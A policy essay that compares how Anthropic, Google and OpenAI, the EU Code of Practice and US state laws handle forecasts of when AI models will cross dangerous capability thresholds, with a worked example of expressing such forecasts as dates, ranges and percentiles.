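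Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a "6x scaling buffer", meant to leave room for further scaling before a model reached a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that "quantitative predictions may become necessary".

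Anthropic then replaced the fixed margin with a modest requirement to give informal estimates of how more scaling and research would affect its models' capabilities. The current policy doesn't include this requirement.

Anthropic was honest to drop a number it could not support, but dropping the informal estimates is harder to defend because the need for them has grown. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewritten policy took effect, the company reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached its AI research threshold, and that doing so required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". Informal estimates would have been subjective too, but readers could have compared them with what happened.

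Google's margin depends on a forecast because it sets each alert threshold to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If the critical level corresponds to 100 points on a test, models gain 5 points a month and the next assessment is four months away, the alert threshold must be 80 or lower. If models begin to gain 10 points a month, it must drop to 60 or lower.

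Google doesn't publish the rate of progress it expects or a fixed interval between assessments. It fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it, and assesses later versions again if they have gained enough ability to undermine the case for accepting the risk. It says it "may" test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes the safety margin too small. A regulator who doesn't know the rate Google assumes can't tell when the margin has become too small.

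When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards. If the model is well short of the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. That is a sensible way to deal with a false alarm, but without a record of past thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether the company has repeatedly changed the threshold as its models improved.

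Google may also wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific safeguards, because it cannot always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need. Anthropic likewise found it "overly rigid" to list specific controls for future levels of capability. Their concern is reasonable, since a safeguard chosen in 2023 could be useless against a 2027 model. But some safeguards take a long time to build, and if a developer starts on them only when the model arrives, they will not be ready in time. For example, Google recommends extra protections for AI that can fully automate the work of Google's research teams, including isolating the model's files and strengthening data centres.

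OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation effort as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may bring out more once people are using it. In the earlier example of a model that scores 90 against a trigger of 100, the result would mean "at least 90". This correction is useful, but it doesn't show how much higher the true figure might be.

OpenAI also writes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. This is hard to reconcile with treating results as lower bounds, because a model that scores at least 60 might later score 100. The two statements are consistent only if the company rules out a threshold when the score is far below it. The assessment then depends mostly on the size of that gap, for which OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety margins".

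When OpenAI accepts a risk, it internally records its reasons and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. Such a record would be valuable in a forecast. If it named a new tool or a certain increase in computing power, a regulator could watch for that change.

### What the companies report as models improve

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most detailed regular disclosures that any of the three frameworks requires. For each model that a report covers, the company must describe:

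- the ways the model might cause a catastrophe, and how the company chose which ones to assess
- evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour
- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the risk that remains, for each threat and overall
- whether the benefits justify that risk
- plans to keep monitoring and reducing it

Anthropic must also review changes to its safeguards, decisions to use new models internally and any safety goals it missed, but it doesn't have to review what it expected its models to be able to do. The policy mentions future capabilities only for cases where the company argues that it may proceed because competitors already impose similar risks. It must then compare its current and future models with theirs.

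Reports can also be up to seven months out of date, because each one describes the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months later. If the pace of AI progress had doubled, as much would change in those seven months as used to change in fourteen. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. This limits how outdated the information can become, but the analysis comes after the model is already in use.

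In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic assessed the danger based on what it knew about its systems' capabilities and its existing safeguards. It also used something close to a real forecast. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic had asked staff about the chance that, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, using 50% as the threshold.

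METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. It also wanted Anthropic to make clear that one of the people surveyed had never directly answered the question. Employees who work with a model every day can give reasonable evidence about its near-term capabilities, but they have a stake in the result. The format was better than the evidence, because the company could have checked three months later whether the model could do the job and published the answer.

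Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* expresses probabilities in words in its headings. It calls severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment "very unlikely" in the company's current models, but in two of the supporting arguments, which concern training methods, it calls such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Among its limitations, it lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", a source of uncertainty for any capability forecast.

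Naming a limitation helps only if it affects the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic several times essentially concedes an objection without changing its conclusions. If a company believes that capabilities might jump, it should widen the range of its estimate for the next model.

Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can't tell from these labels how far the risk rose or when the company expects to call it "moderate".

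OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The new model will presumably have its own report, so the exemption saves duplicate work. Still, the company can forecast with some confidence at that point that a stronger model is coming, and under its framework that knowledge is only a reason to skip an update.

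Google plans to inform governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, so the notice would come when the danger already exists. It may include test results and plans for safeguards.

### Dates for safeguards but not for capabilities

Anthropic already publishes dated forecasts about its own safety work. One former goal, archived in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to develop an internal method for finding ways round the filters that block questions about biological and chemical weapons. The method had to match or beat all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. In February 2026, Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027. It had "moderate confidence" of success, explaining that progress on a research problem can be hard to predict. It completed the work on 6 October,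 almost three months early.

That goal had a date, a degree of confidence, a reason for doubt and a published result. Anthropic could describe a capability threshold in the same way. One success doesn't show that its forecasts are well calibrated, and safeguards are easier to forecast than capabilities because the company can assign more people to a late project. But Anthropic also controls much of what determines its next model, including when training begins and how much computing power to use.

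A regulator needs to know both when a company expects a safeguard to be ready and when the model that needs it might be ready. Suppose a company expects the safeguard in January and sees a 20% chance that the model will be ready by the previous October. Unless the company delays the model, it faces a 20% chance of a gap of at least three months. The regulator can ask about that gap now only if it knows both dates.

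Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents' actions and how they divide up their computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and plans to give outside evaluators access to check them. Such measurements could supply some of the evidence for a capability forecast. They describe the present, but several years of them would give forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

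Outsiders are already publishing capability forecasts. In November, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Anthropic has better evidence for or against that forecast than anyone outside the company. METR saw much of that evidence but could not share most of what it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers.

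### Twelve frameworks graded on 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. The paper comes from SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. The 65 grading criteria come from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which draws on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its own decisions.

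Researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, where 0% means no mention and 50% means decent information with important gaps. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The Emirati company G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each scored 16%, and the last three companies scored between 8% and 11%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting what others already do.

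Adopting each other's best practices would help companies least with risk analysis, where a framework combining all of them would still score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. None published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, so regulators who want probabilities cannot point to an example from these companies.

Meta scored highest on describing how harm might come about, with 41%. It starts from an outcome, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, then sets out a scenario and the abilities that would make it possible. This would be a good basis for a forecast, because the company could estimate when a model will have each of those abilities. Microsoft scored only 7% on identifying risks but 28% on reducing them, the third-highest score in that area. Amazon scored 11% and 23% on the same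 two measures, and was one of only two companies to suggest that open-ended attempts to attack a model might reveal new kinds of risk.

xAI scored 5% on reducing risk, the lowest of the twelve. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, it released Grok 4, a model whose performance on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework followed in August without them.

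Stelling and colleagues gave frameworks lower scores for phrases like "may consider", which most companies use for important decisions such as pausing development. They suggest that current frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. The same wording would make a forecast useless, since nobody could show that it was wrong.

The study grades what companies have written, so a developer could score well with a clear threshold that is far too high, or score badly because it didn't describe its careful work. Other graders have ranked companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, and the study's criteria come from a proposal by some SaferAI staff. The researchers disclose their work for G42 and publish the reasoning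 behind every score.

The grades are also out of date for the leading companies. The assessment closed before Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and before Google published version 3.1 in April.

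## What AI law already asks developers to forecast

The EU's Code of Practice requires a dated capability forecast in the version of a company's safety framework that goes to the AI Office, though the versions companies publish contain none. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets this requirement in the first measure of its safety chapter, which most of the leading developers have signed. California and New York require a developer to explain how it will recognise a dangerous model, but not to estimate when it will have one.

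### The duty to estimate when the next risk tier will arrive

Under Measure 1.1, a developer must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model in a higher systemic risk tier than any of its existing models. It must justify the estimate and give the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts pooled with other developers.

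A systemic risk tier is a level of risk defined by what a model can do. Developers write their own tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one the model has not reached. They need tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If tiers don't suit some other risk, a developer may use different criteria and doesn't have to estimate timing. Each signatory with a model powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply should therefore have given the AI Office at least four estimates of timing.

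For cyberattacks, a developer might write: "Our best model is in tier 2. We see an 80% chance that our first tier 3 model will arrive between March and December 2027. We assume that our new data centre opens on time and that extra computing power keeps improving hacking skill at the same rate. If our tests understate what the current model can do, tier 3 is closer than we think."

The duty applies to all of a developer's models, including those only its staff use. This is sensible because thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a misaligned one can do damage inside the company.

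The wording still leaves developers a lot of freedom. They must justify their estimate, but giving a range or distribution is optional, so a single date with reasons would seem to comply. The Code also doesn't define how likely an event must be before a developer "reasonably foresees" it. The developer in the earlier example, which saw a 10% chance of crossing its threshold by June 2027 and a 50% chance by March 2028, could defend either date as its estimate. If the AI Office guessed wrong about which one the developer meant, the Office's plans would be off by nine months.

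Estimates from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company chooses how far apart to set its tiers. Suppose two developers have models that score 60 on the same hacking tests and gain 2 points a month. One sets its next tier at 70 and forecasts reaching it in five months, while the other sets its next tier at 100 and forecasts 20 months. The first developer looks four times closer to danger, although the models are equally capable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose how much risk to accept but must do so in advance, so they can't relax their criteria just before a release. That makes each company's estimates more consistent over time, but still not comparable with another company's.

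The duty also covers only the next tier. A developer that expects to reach tier 3 in June 2027 and tier 4 three months later has to report only the first date, although a regulator would want to know both.

A developer that used all of this freedom would take a legal risk. In one of the Code's recitals, the introductory clauses that guide its interpretation, signatories accept that every measure should serve the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. An estimate of "some time after 2026" might meet the wording of Measure 1.1, but it wouldn't help anyone assess that risk.

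### When the AI Office receives the estimate

The AI Act contains a small forecasting duty. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's threshold for systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10^25 training operations. A developer can usually work out from its training plan, before the run has finished, whether a model will meet it.

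After notifying the Commission, a signatory has four weeks to approve its framework and then five business days to share it. The AI Office should therefore receive a new developer's first estimates within about seven weeks of the developer learning that its model will qualify. The developer must also approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model.

Developers must keep the framework up to date and record how and why they changed it. If a developer moves its estimate for tier 3 from 2029 to 2027, the AI Office should see both dates and the reason. Developers don't have to report how accurate their earlier estimates were, but the office can work this out from the old versions.

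Measure 1.3 requires a developer to review its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has good reason to think the framework has become inadequate or soon will. One such reason is that a model is likely to gain materially different capabilities. In the review, the developer considers how it expects to build, release and use its models over the next 12 months. Suppose a company plans to have AI agents run most of its experiments by next summer, but its framework covers only the risks from models that customers use. The review should catch this gap in time to close it. The developer does not have to send the review to the AI Office, so the office would need to ask for it.

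Under another recital, the AI Office treats information about future plans as subject to change, and EU confidentiality rules protect it. A company can tell the office that it plans to start a training run in March and then start it in July. Without this protection, companies would have a reason to disclose as little as possible. But the recital probably wouldn't excuse a developer that never believed the March date.

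### From a forecast to a decision

When a developer decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, Measure 4.1 requires it to include a safety margin. The margin must take account of uncertainty about:

- the source of the danger, for example because the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example because of weak elicitation or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past
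- the safeguards, which people may get round or switch off.

The reference to past accuracy gives developers a reason to track how accurate their assessments turn out to be. A company whose last three assessments understated its models' capabilities should use a wider margin than one whose assessments were accurate.

Uncertainty about safeguards can matter as much as uncertainty about capabilities. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in tests, so that 10 in every 1,000 get through. If attackers adapt and the filter blocks only 95%, 50 get through, which is five times as many even though the model hasn't changed.

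The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size. Developers must describe the margin in the Model Report, a document about each model's risks that they give to the AI Office, so the office can check whether the margin is reasonable.

Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed with a model only if it has assessed the risk as acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act first, such as by adding safeguards, limiting who can use the model or keeping it off the market. It must then assess the risk again. For example, a developer can't rely only on tests showing that a model is safe to release today if its staff know that a tool due in six weeks will let the model carry out long cyberattacks.

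This duty provides limited early warning. The Code doesn't define "soon", and the duty concerns the risks of a particular model. If a developer estimates that its next model will reach tier 3 in a year, Measure 4.2 doesn't apply to that model until development begins, which may be too late for a safeguard that takes a year to build. The framework must outline the safeguards that each tier would need, but it doesn't have to give their lead times.

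Some frameworks also contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer proceed because competitors already impose similar risks. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

### Keeping the forecast current after release

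Users often get more out of a model than its developer did. Suppose a model scores 90 at release and the next tier begins at 100. If customers' tools later raise its score to 95, the model has closed half the gap without a new training run, and the developer should move its estimated date for reaching the next tier earlier. Measure 3.5 requires developers to make their best efforts to collect information for these estimates once a model is in use. CADE reports that at the July meeting, the AI Office explained how developers could use data on customers' behaviour for monitoring.

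The Code also lists forecasts of general trends, such as how quickly algorithms will become more efficient and how much computing power, data and energy the industry will use, as one optional way for developers to gather information about a risk. In another recital, signatories accept that they should consider current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks.

In the Model Report, the developer must explain why it considers the risk acceptable and name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. A developer might write that its explanation depends on the model being unable to work on a network attack unaided for more than an hour. If someone shows that the model can do so, the developer must update the report. The condition can trigger an update even if nobody can predict when it will be met.

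The report must also cover the developer's plans for the next six months. Measure 7.3 requires a general description of the techniques and resources the developer intends to use to develop the model further, including other AI models. The developer must also describe how future versions and more advanced models may differ in what they can do and how they tend to behave, and which new safeguards it plans for them. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring a forecast of the next model's abilities, but it doesn't require any probabilities, so a developer could write "It may be better at programming," which would be true of almost any new model.

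Developers normally update the report every six months for their most capable models, so each new six-month plan should arrive as the previous one ends. If the AI Office believes that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim version without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, but it can leave the six-month plan for the full report.

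Developers must also report to the AI Office any discoveries that have wider implications, such as a scaling law that suggests a new way to improve models. If three competitors report the same kind of discovery within a few months, the AI Office has grounds to doubt every estimate that assumes the old rate of progress.

### Who has signed and what the Commission can enforce

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the forecasting duties. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it believed the Code restricted innovation. The Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

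A company may withdraw from the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the Code. Other companies must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta could decide not to estimate when it will reach the next tier, but it might then have to explain what it does instead.

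The forecasting duty has a weak legal basis. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't mention timelines. A signatory that left out its estimates would break a voluntary commitment, but the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act. Following the Code also doesn't prove that a company has complied with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

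The Commission does have strong powers to find out what a developer expects. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, so a company that hid its internal forecast when asked would risk a large fine.

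The AI Office prefers to start with private technical discussions and can use its formal powers if those aren't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

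The AI Office has also launched a confidential whistleblower tool, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A company's employee could use it to report that colleagues expect to reach the next tier a year before the date in the framework.

### American laws describe a process

American lawmakers have mostly required developers to explain how they manage risk. The table separates those duties from duties to forecast.

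| | What developers must describe | What developers must forecast |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Risk tiers, tests, safeguards and safety margins | When they will exceed the highest tier reached so far; how future models may differ |
| California's SB 53 | Thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and response to incidents | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | Nothing so far |
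| US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | Security measures and test results, if asked | Large training runs planned within six months |

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, the core of SB 53, lists ten topics that a large developer must cover in its framework, including how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. A developer could cover all ten thoroughly without estimating when any model will reach a threshold. The report it publishes with each new model covers that model, and the summaries it sends to the Office of Emergency Services cover assessments it has already made.

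Under SB 53, a company's duties can depend on its plans in one respect. It counts as a frontier developer once it has started training a model and intends to use enough computing power to pass the legal threshold. However, it doesn't have to tell the state about those plans.

The law could make voluntary forecasts more credible. According to the full text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework to publish a capability forecast every six months, California's Attorney General could sue it for missing one. But the law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep forecasts out of the framework, since a company can't be penalized for breaking a promise it never made.

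SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer publicly forecasts that it will cross a dangerous threshold in 2029, then crosses it in 2027. The exception should protect the company if it believed the forecast and had sound reasons for it. It wouldn't protect a company whose managers privately expected 2027, and it shouldn't protect one whose managers sincerely expected 2029 but had ignored their own test results.

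New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. Developers therefore have no forecasting duty in New York either. Penalties are higher for repeat violations, at up to $3 million.

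New York could add a forecasting duty more easily than California. Its RAISE Act creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. That regulator may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It might be able to require an estimate like the EU's without a new law.

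Federal policy could limit what either state does. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the act shortly after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

The federal government also proposed a forecasting duty in September 2024. Under the Commerce Department's draft rule, companies would have reported every quarter on any training run of more than 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. They would have reported very large computing clusters in the same way. The department could then have asked about security and the results of safety tests. The draft was based on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department finalized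 the rule.

Those reports would have covered a company's plans but not what the resulting models could do. Plans are easier to check than forecasts of ability, because a large training run needs chips and electricity, and buying them creates records such as orders and contracts. But the size of a run is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, so disclosing both plans and forecasts would work best. If a company told the AI Office that it expected the next tier in 2030, but planned to train a model with ten times as much computing power next spring, the office could ask it to explain the apparent mismatch.

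## Stating a forecast as a point, a range or a probability distribution

The EU Code lets a developer choose how to express its estimate of when its models will reach the next risk tier. This choice affects how worrying the same evidence looks. For example, a developer whose staff see a one-in-five chance that its models will reach the tier early can honestly report a single date as its best guess without disclosing that chance.

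### Three doublings from a threshold

Suppose a developer's best model has a task length of 8 hours at a 50% success rate, and the developer's safety framework requires stronger security at 64 hours. The task length has to double three times to reach that threshold. If it doubles every four months, that will take 12 months. The security takes nine months to build, so the developer seems to have three months to spare.

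The general formula is:

months to the threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current task length)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still to come, which here is log₂(64 ÷ 8) = 3.

Several doubling times are reasonable, including four months. The first results from METR (2026) showed task length doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. With a larger set of tasks, METR cut its estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). If the true doubling time is between three and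 six months, the developer in the example will cross its threshold in 9 to 18 months.

The starting level could be wrong too. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the calculation was set up, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

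Suppose that the true starting level could be half or double the measured 8 hours. The table gives the months until the developer crosses 64 hours.

| True task length today | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 hours | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 16 | 24 |

The forecast now ranges from 6 to 24 months. If the capability arrives at 6 months, security measures that had seemed to be three months early would be ready three months after it.

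Every figure in the table assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. METR assumes this because a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). But equal multiples may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured over the easier range could therefore underestimate how long later doublings will take.

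### From extremes to percentiles

A developer that reports only "6 to 24 months" has not given an 80% range, even if it calculated those figures from 80% ranges.

Suppose the developer puts an 80% chance on the doubling time being between three and six months, and an 80% chance on the true task length being within a factor of two of the measured eight hours. If the remaining 20% is split evenly in each case, there is a 10% chance that the doubling time is under three months and a 10% chance that the true task length is above 16 hours. If the two errors are unrelated, the chance of both is 10% × 10% = 1%. More often, one error partly cancels the other, as when progress is faster than expected but the current model is weaker than it looked. The interval between the earliest and latest dates calculated from these ranges therefore has more than an 80% chance of containing the true date.

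To find the actual 80% range, the developer can run a simulation. A computer picks a doubling time at random, with likelier values coming up more often, then picks a starting level in the same way and works out the date. It does this 10,000 times and sorts the dates from earliest to latest. The 80% range runs from the 1,000th date (the 10th percentile) to the 9,000th (the 90th percentile), and the 5,000th is the median.

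If each input is given a bell curve on a scale where halving and doubling are equally large errors, the three percentiles are about 7½, 12½ and 20 months. About 92% of the results fall between 6 and 24 months, and about 64% between 9 and 18. In about 20% of them, the developer crosses the threshold before the security measures, which take nine months, are ready. The point forecast of 12 months was close to the median but did not show this 20% risk.

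The simulation treats the two errors as unrelated, but they may be related. For example, if testers are getting worse at bringing out what new models can do, they will underestimate both the current level and the recent pace. If the two errors always went together, the 80% range would be the full 6 to 24 months, and the chance that security is not ready in time would rise to about 27%. A developer that reports percentiles should therefore state which inputs it treated as independent.

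### What a regulator can do with each form

The table below expresses the forecast from the example in six ways. The scenarios are illustrative.

| Form | Example | A regulator can | A regulator can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| One date | 12 months | Compare it with a safeguard's lead time | Judge the chance of an earlier arrival |
| Range with no probability | 9 to 18 months | See that the date is uncertain | Judge the chance of a date outside the range |
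| Range with a probability | 80% chance of 7½ to 20 months | Plan for the early edge | See which part of the range is likeliest |
| Three percentiles | 7½, 12½ and 20 months | Estimate the chance of arrival by any date in between | See how early the earliest 10% of cases could be |
| Probability by a fixed date | 20% within nine months | Decide about a safeguard with that lead time | Decide about one with a different lead time |
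| Scenarios | 7 months if AI speeds up research, 12 if trends continue, 18 if a data centre opens late | Watch for signs of each one | Weigh them against each other without probabilities |

If a developer forecasts only a single date for crossing a capability threshold, readers can't tell whether that date is the median, the most likely month, the target in the company's plan or a cautious early estimate. If the forecast is month 12 and the developer crosses the threshold in month 10, nobody can tell whether the forecast was bad or just missed by chance.

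A range with no stated probability can mislead even when the developer reports it honestly. Two developers with identical beliefs could report "9 to 18 months" and "6 to 24 months" because the first is giving a 64% range and the second a 92% range. The AI Office might conclude that the first developer knows more about its own progress.

A probability by a fixed date is easy to check, since the developer will either have crossed the threshold by then or not. It also answers the practical question directly when there is only one safeguard to build. But suppose the framework also requires a secure data centre that takes 15 months to build. In the simulation, the developer crosses the threshold within 15 months about 69% of the time, which an official could not work out from "20% within nine months". With the three percentiles, the official could draw straight lines between them and estimate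 about 22% for nine months and 63% for 15, which is close enough to show that the data centre is more urgent.

A few percentiles describe the earliest and latest possible arrival dates poorly. If the 10th percentile is 7½ months, the chance of arrival within three months could be almost zero, or it could be 9%. If the threshold concerns something that could kill many people, the regulator may also want the 1st or 5th percentile, though the developer will have less evidence for it. A forecast may also have no 90th percentile. A developer that sees a 15% chance of never crossing the threshold, perhaps because it might stop training larger models, can't give a date by which it is 90% sure to have crossed it. It should be allowed to write "beyond 2035" or "never" instead of inventing a date.

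Scenarios are the only form in the table that includes causes. An official who reads that the forecast date depends on a data centre can later ask whether its construction is on schedule. But readers who see three scenarios without probabilities may assume that all three are equally likely or that nothing else could happen. Giving each scenario a probability solves the first problem, and adding a fourth line for "something else" helps with the second.

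### METR's two templates

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines several of these ways of stating a forecast. It is a fill-in-the-blanks document that shows developers how they might comply with the EU Code and California's SB 53. For each risk, the section on timelines has a sentence with blanks for the probability of exceeding the highest tier reached so far and the number of months that probability covers. Below it are spaces for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, a justification, the underlying assumptions and the uncertainty factors.

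Here is how the developer in the example might fill it in:

- **Estimate:** a 20% probability within 9 months
- **Percentiles:** 7½, 12½ and 20 months
- **Justification:** the trend in task length since 2023, and our own tests
- **Assumptions:** each doubling takes as long as the last; errors in the trend and in the starting level are unrelated
- **Uncertainty factors:** few long tasks to test on; possible weak elicitation; a faster or slower trend

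If the regulator asks for both a probability and the percentiles, it can check them against each other. Had the developer reported a 5% chance within 9 months and a 10th percentile of 7½ months, the two would contradict each other, because that percentile implies at least a 10% chance within 9 months. Someone at the company would probably have filled in the form without doing the calculation.

According to the template, these estimates are meant to help developers put safeguards in place in time, but the timeline section has no space for how long the safeguards take. This matters because some safeguards must be ready before the forecast date. In the August 2025 version of the draft, METR's example tier for cyberattacks was a model that could solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours. The developer would need security able to stop most thieves before developing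 such a model, and further protections before releasing it. If training takes three months and the 10th percentile of the forecast is 7½ months away, the developer should compare the time it needs to set up that security with 4½ months.

METR warns that its draft may not fully comply with either set of rules and isn't what it would recommend if there were no regulation. The draft is therefore good evidence that the form is workable in principle, but weak evidence that it is the best one.

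METR's other template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is for companies whose models are well behind the leaders. A company using it sets thresholds on cheap tests of general ability and of skills relevant to weapons, hacking and AI research. It then uses scaling laws to forecast how much computing power a model would need in training to exceed those thresholds. Every three to six months, the company discusses its scores with an outside auditor, along with its scaling laws or its estimates of when it will pass the thresholds. The chief executive and the rest of the company also get periodic forecasts.

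Suppose a company forecasts that it will exceed a capability threshold with six times the computing power of its current best model. It plans a run with three times as much in spring and one with ten times as much in winter, so it should prepare for the winter run to exceed the threshold. If that run slips to the following summer, the expected date moves while the forecast stays at six times the computing power. An auditor can therefore tell whether the company has changed its mind about the technology or only about its schedule, which is hard to tell from a forecast given only as a date.

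Like a date, the multiple needs a range. If it could be anywhere from 3 to 12 times, the spring run might already be enough. Under METR's template, the company repeats the full tests at least every six months, even if it has trained nothing larger, to catch improvements made after the initial training.

A company that passes one of these early thresholds takes on stricter duties. Before each increase in scale, it has to argue in writing that the next models won't cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards, and an outside party has to approve that argument. It also has to publish a timeline that shows when it plans to reach higher levels of security alongside when it expects capabilities to advance.

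### False precision

A common worry is that percentiles make guesswork look like measurement. The example's 10th percentile, 7½ months, came from two ranges that somebody chose, and an official who sees it on a form may forget that.

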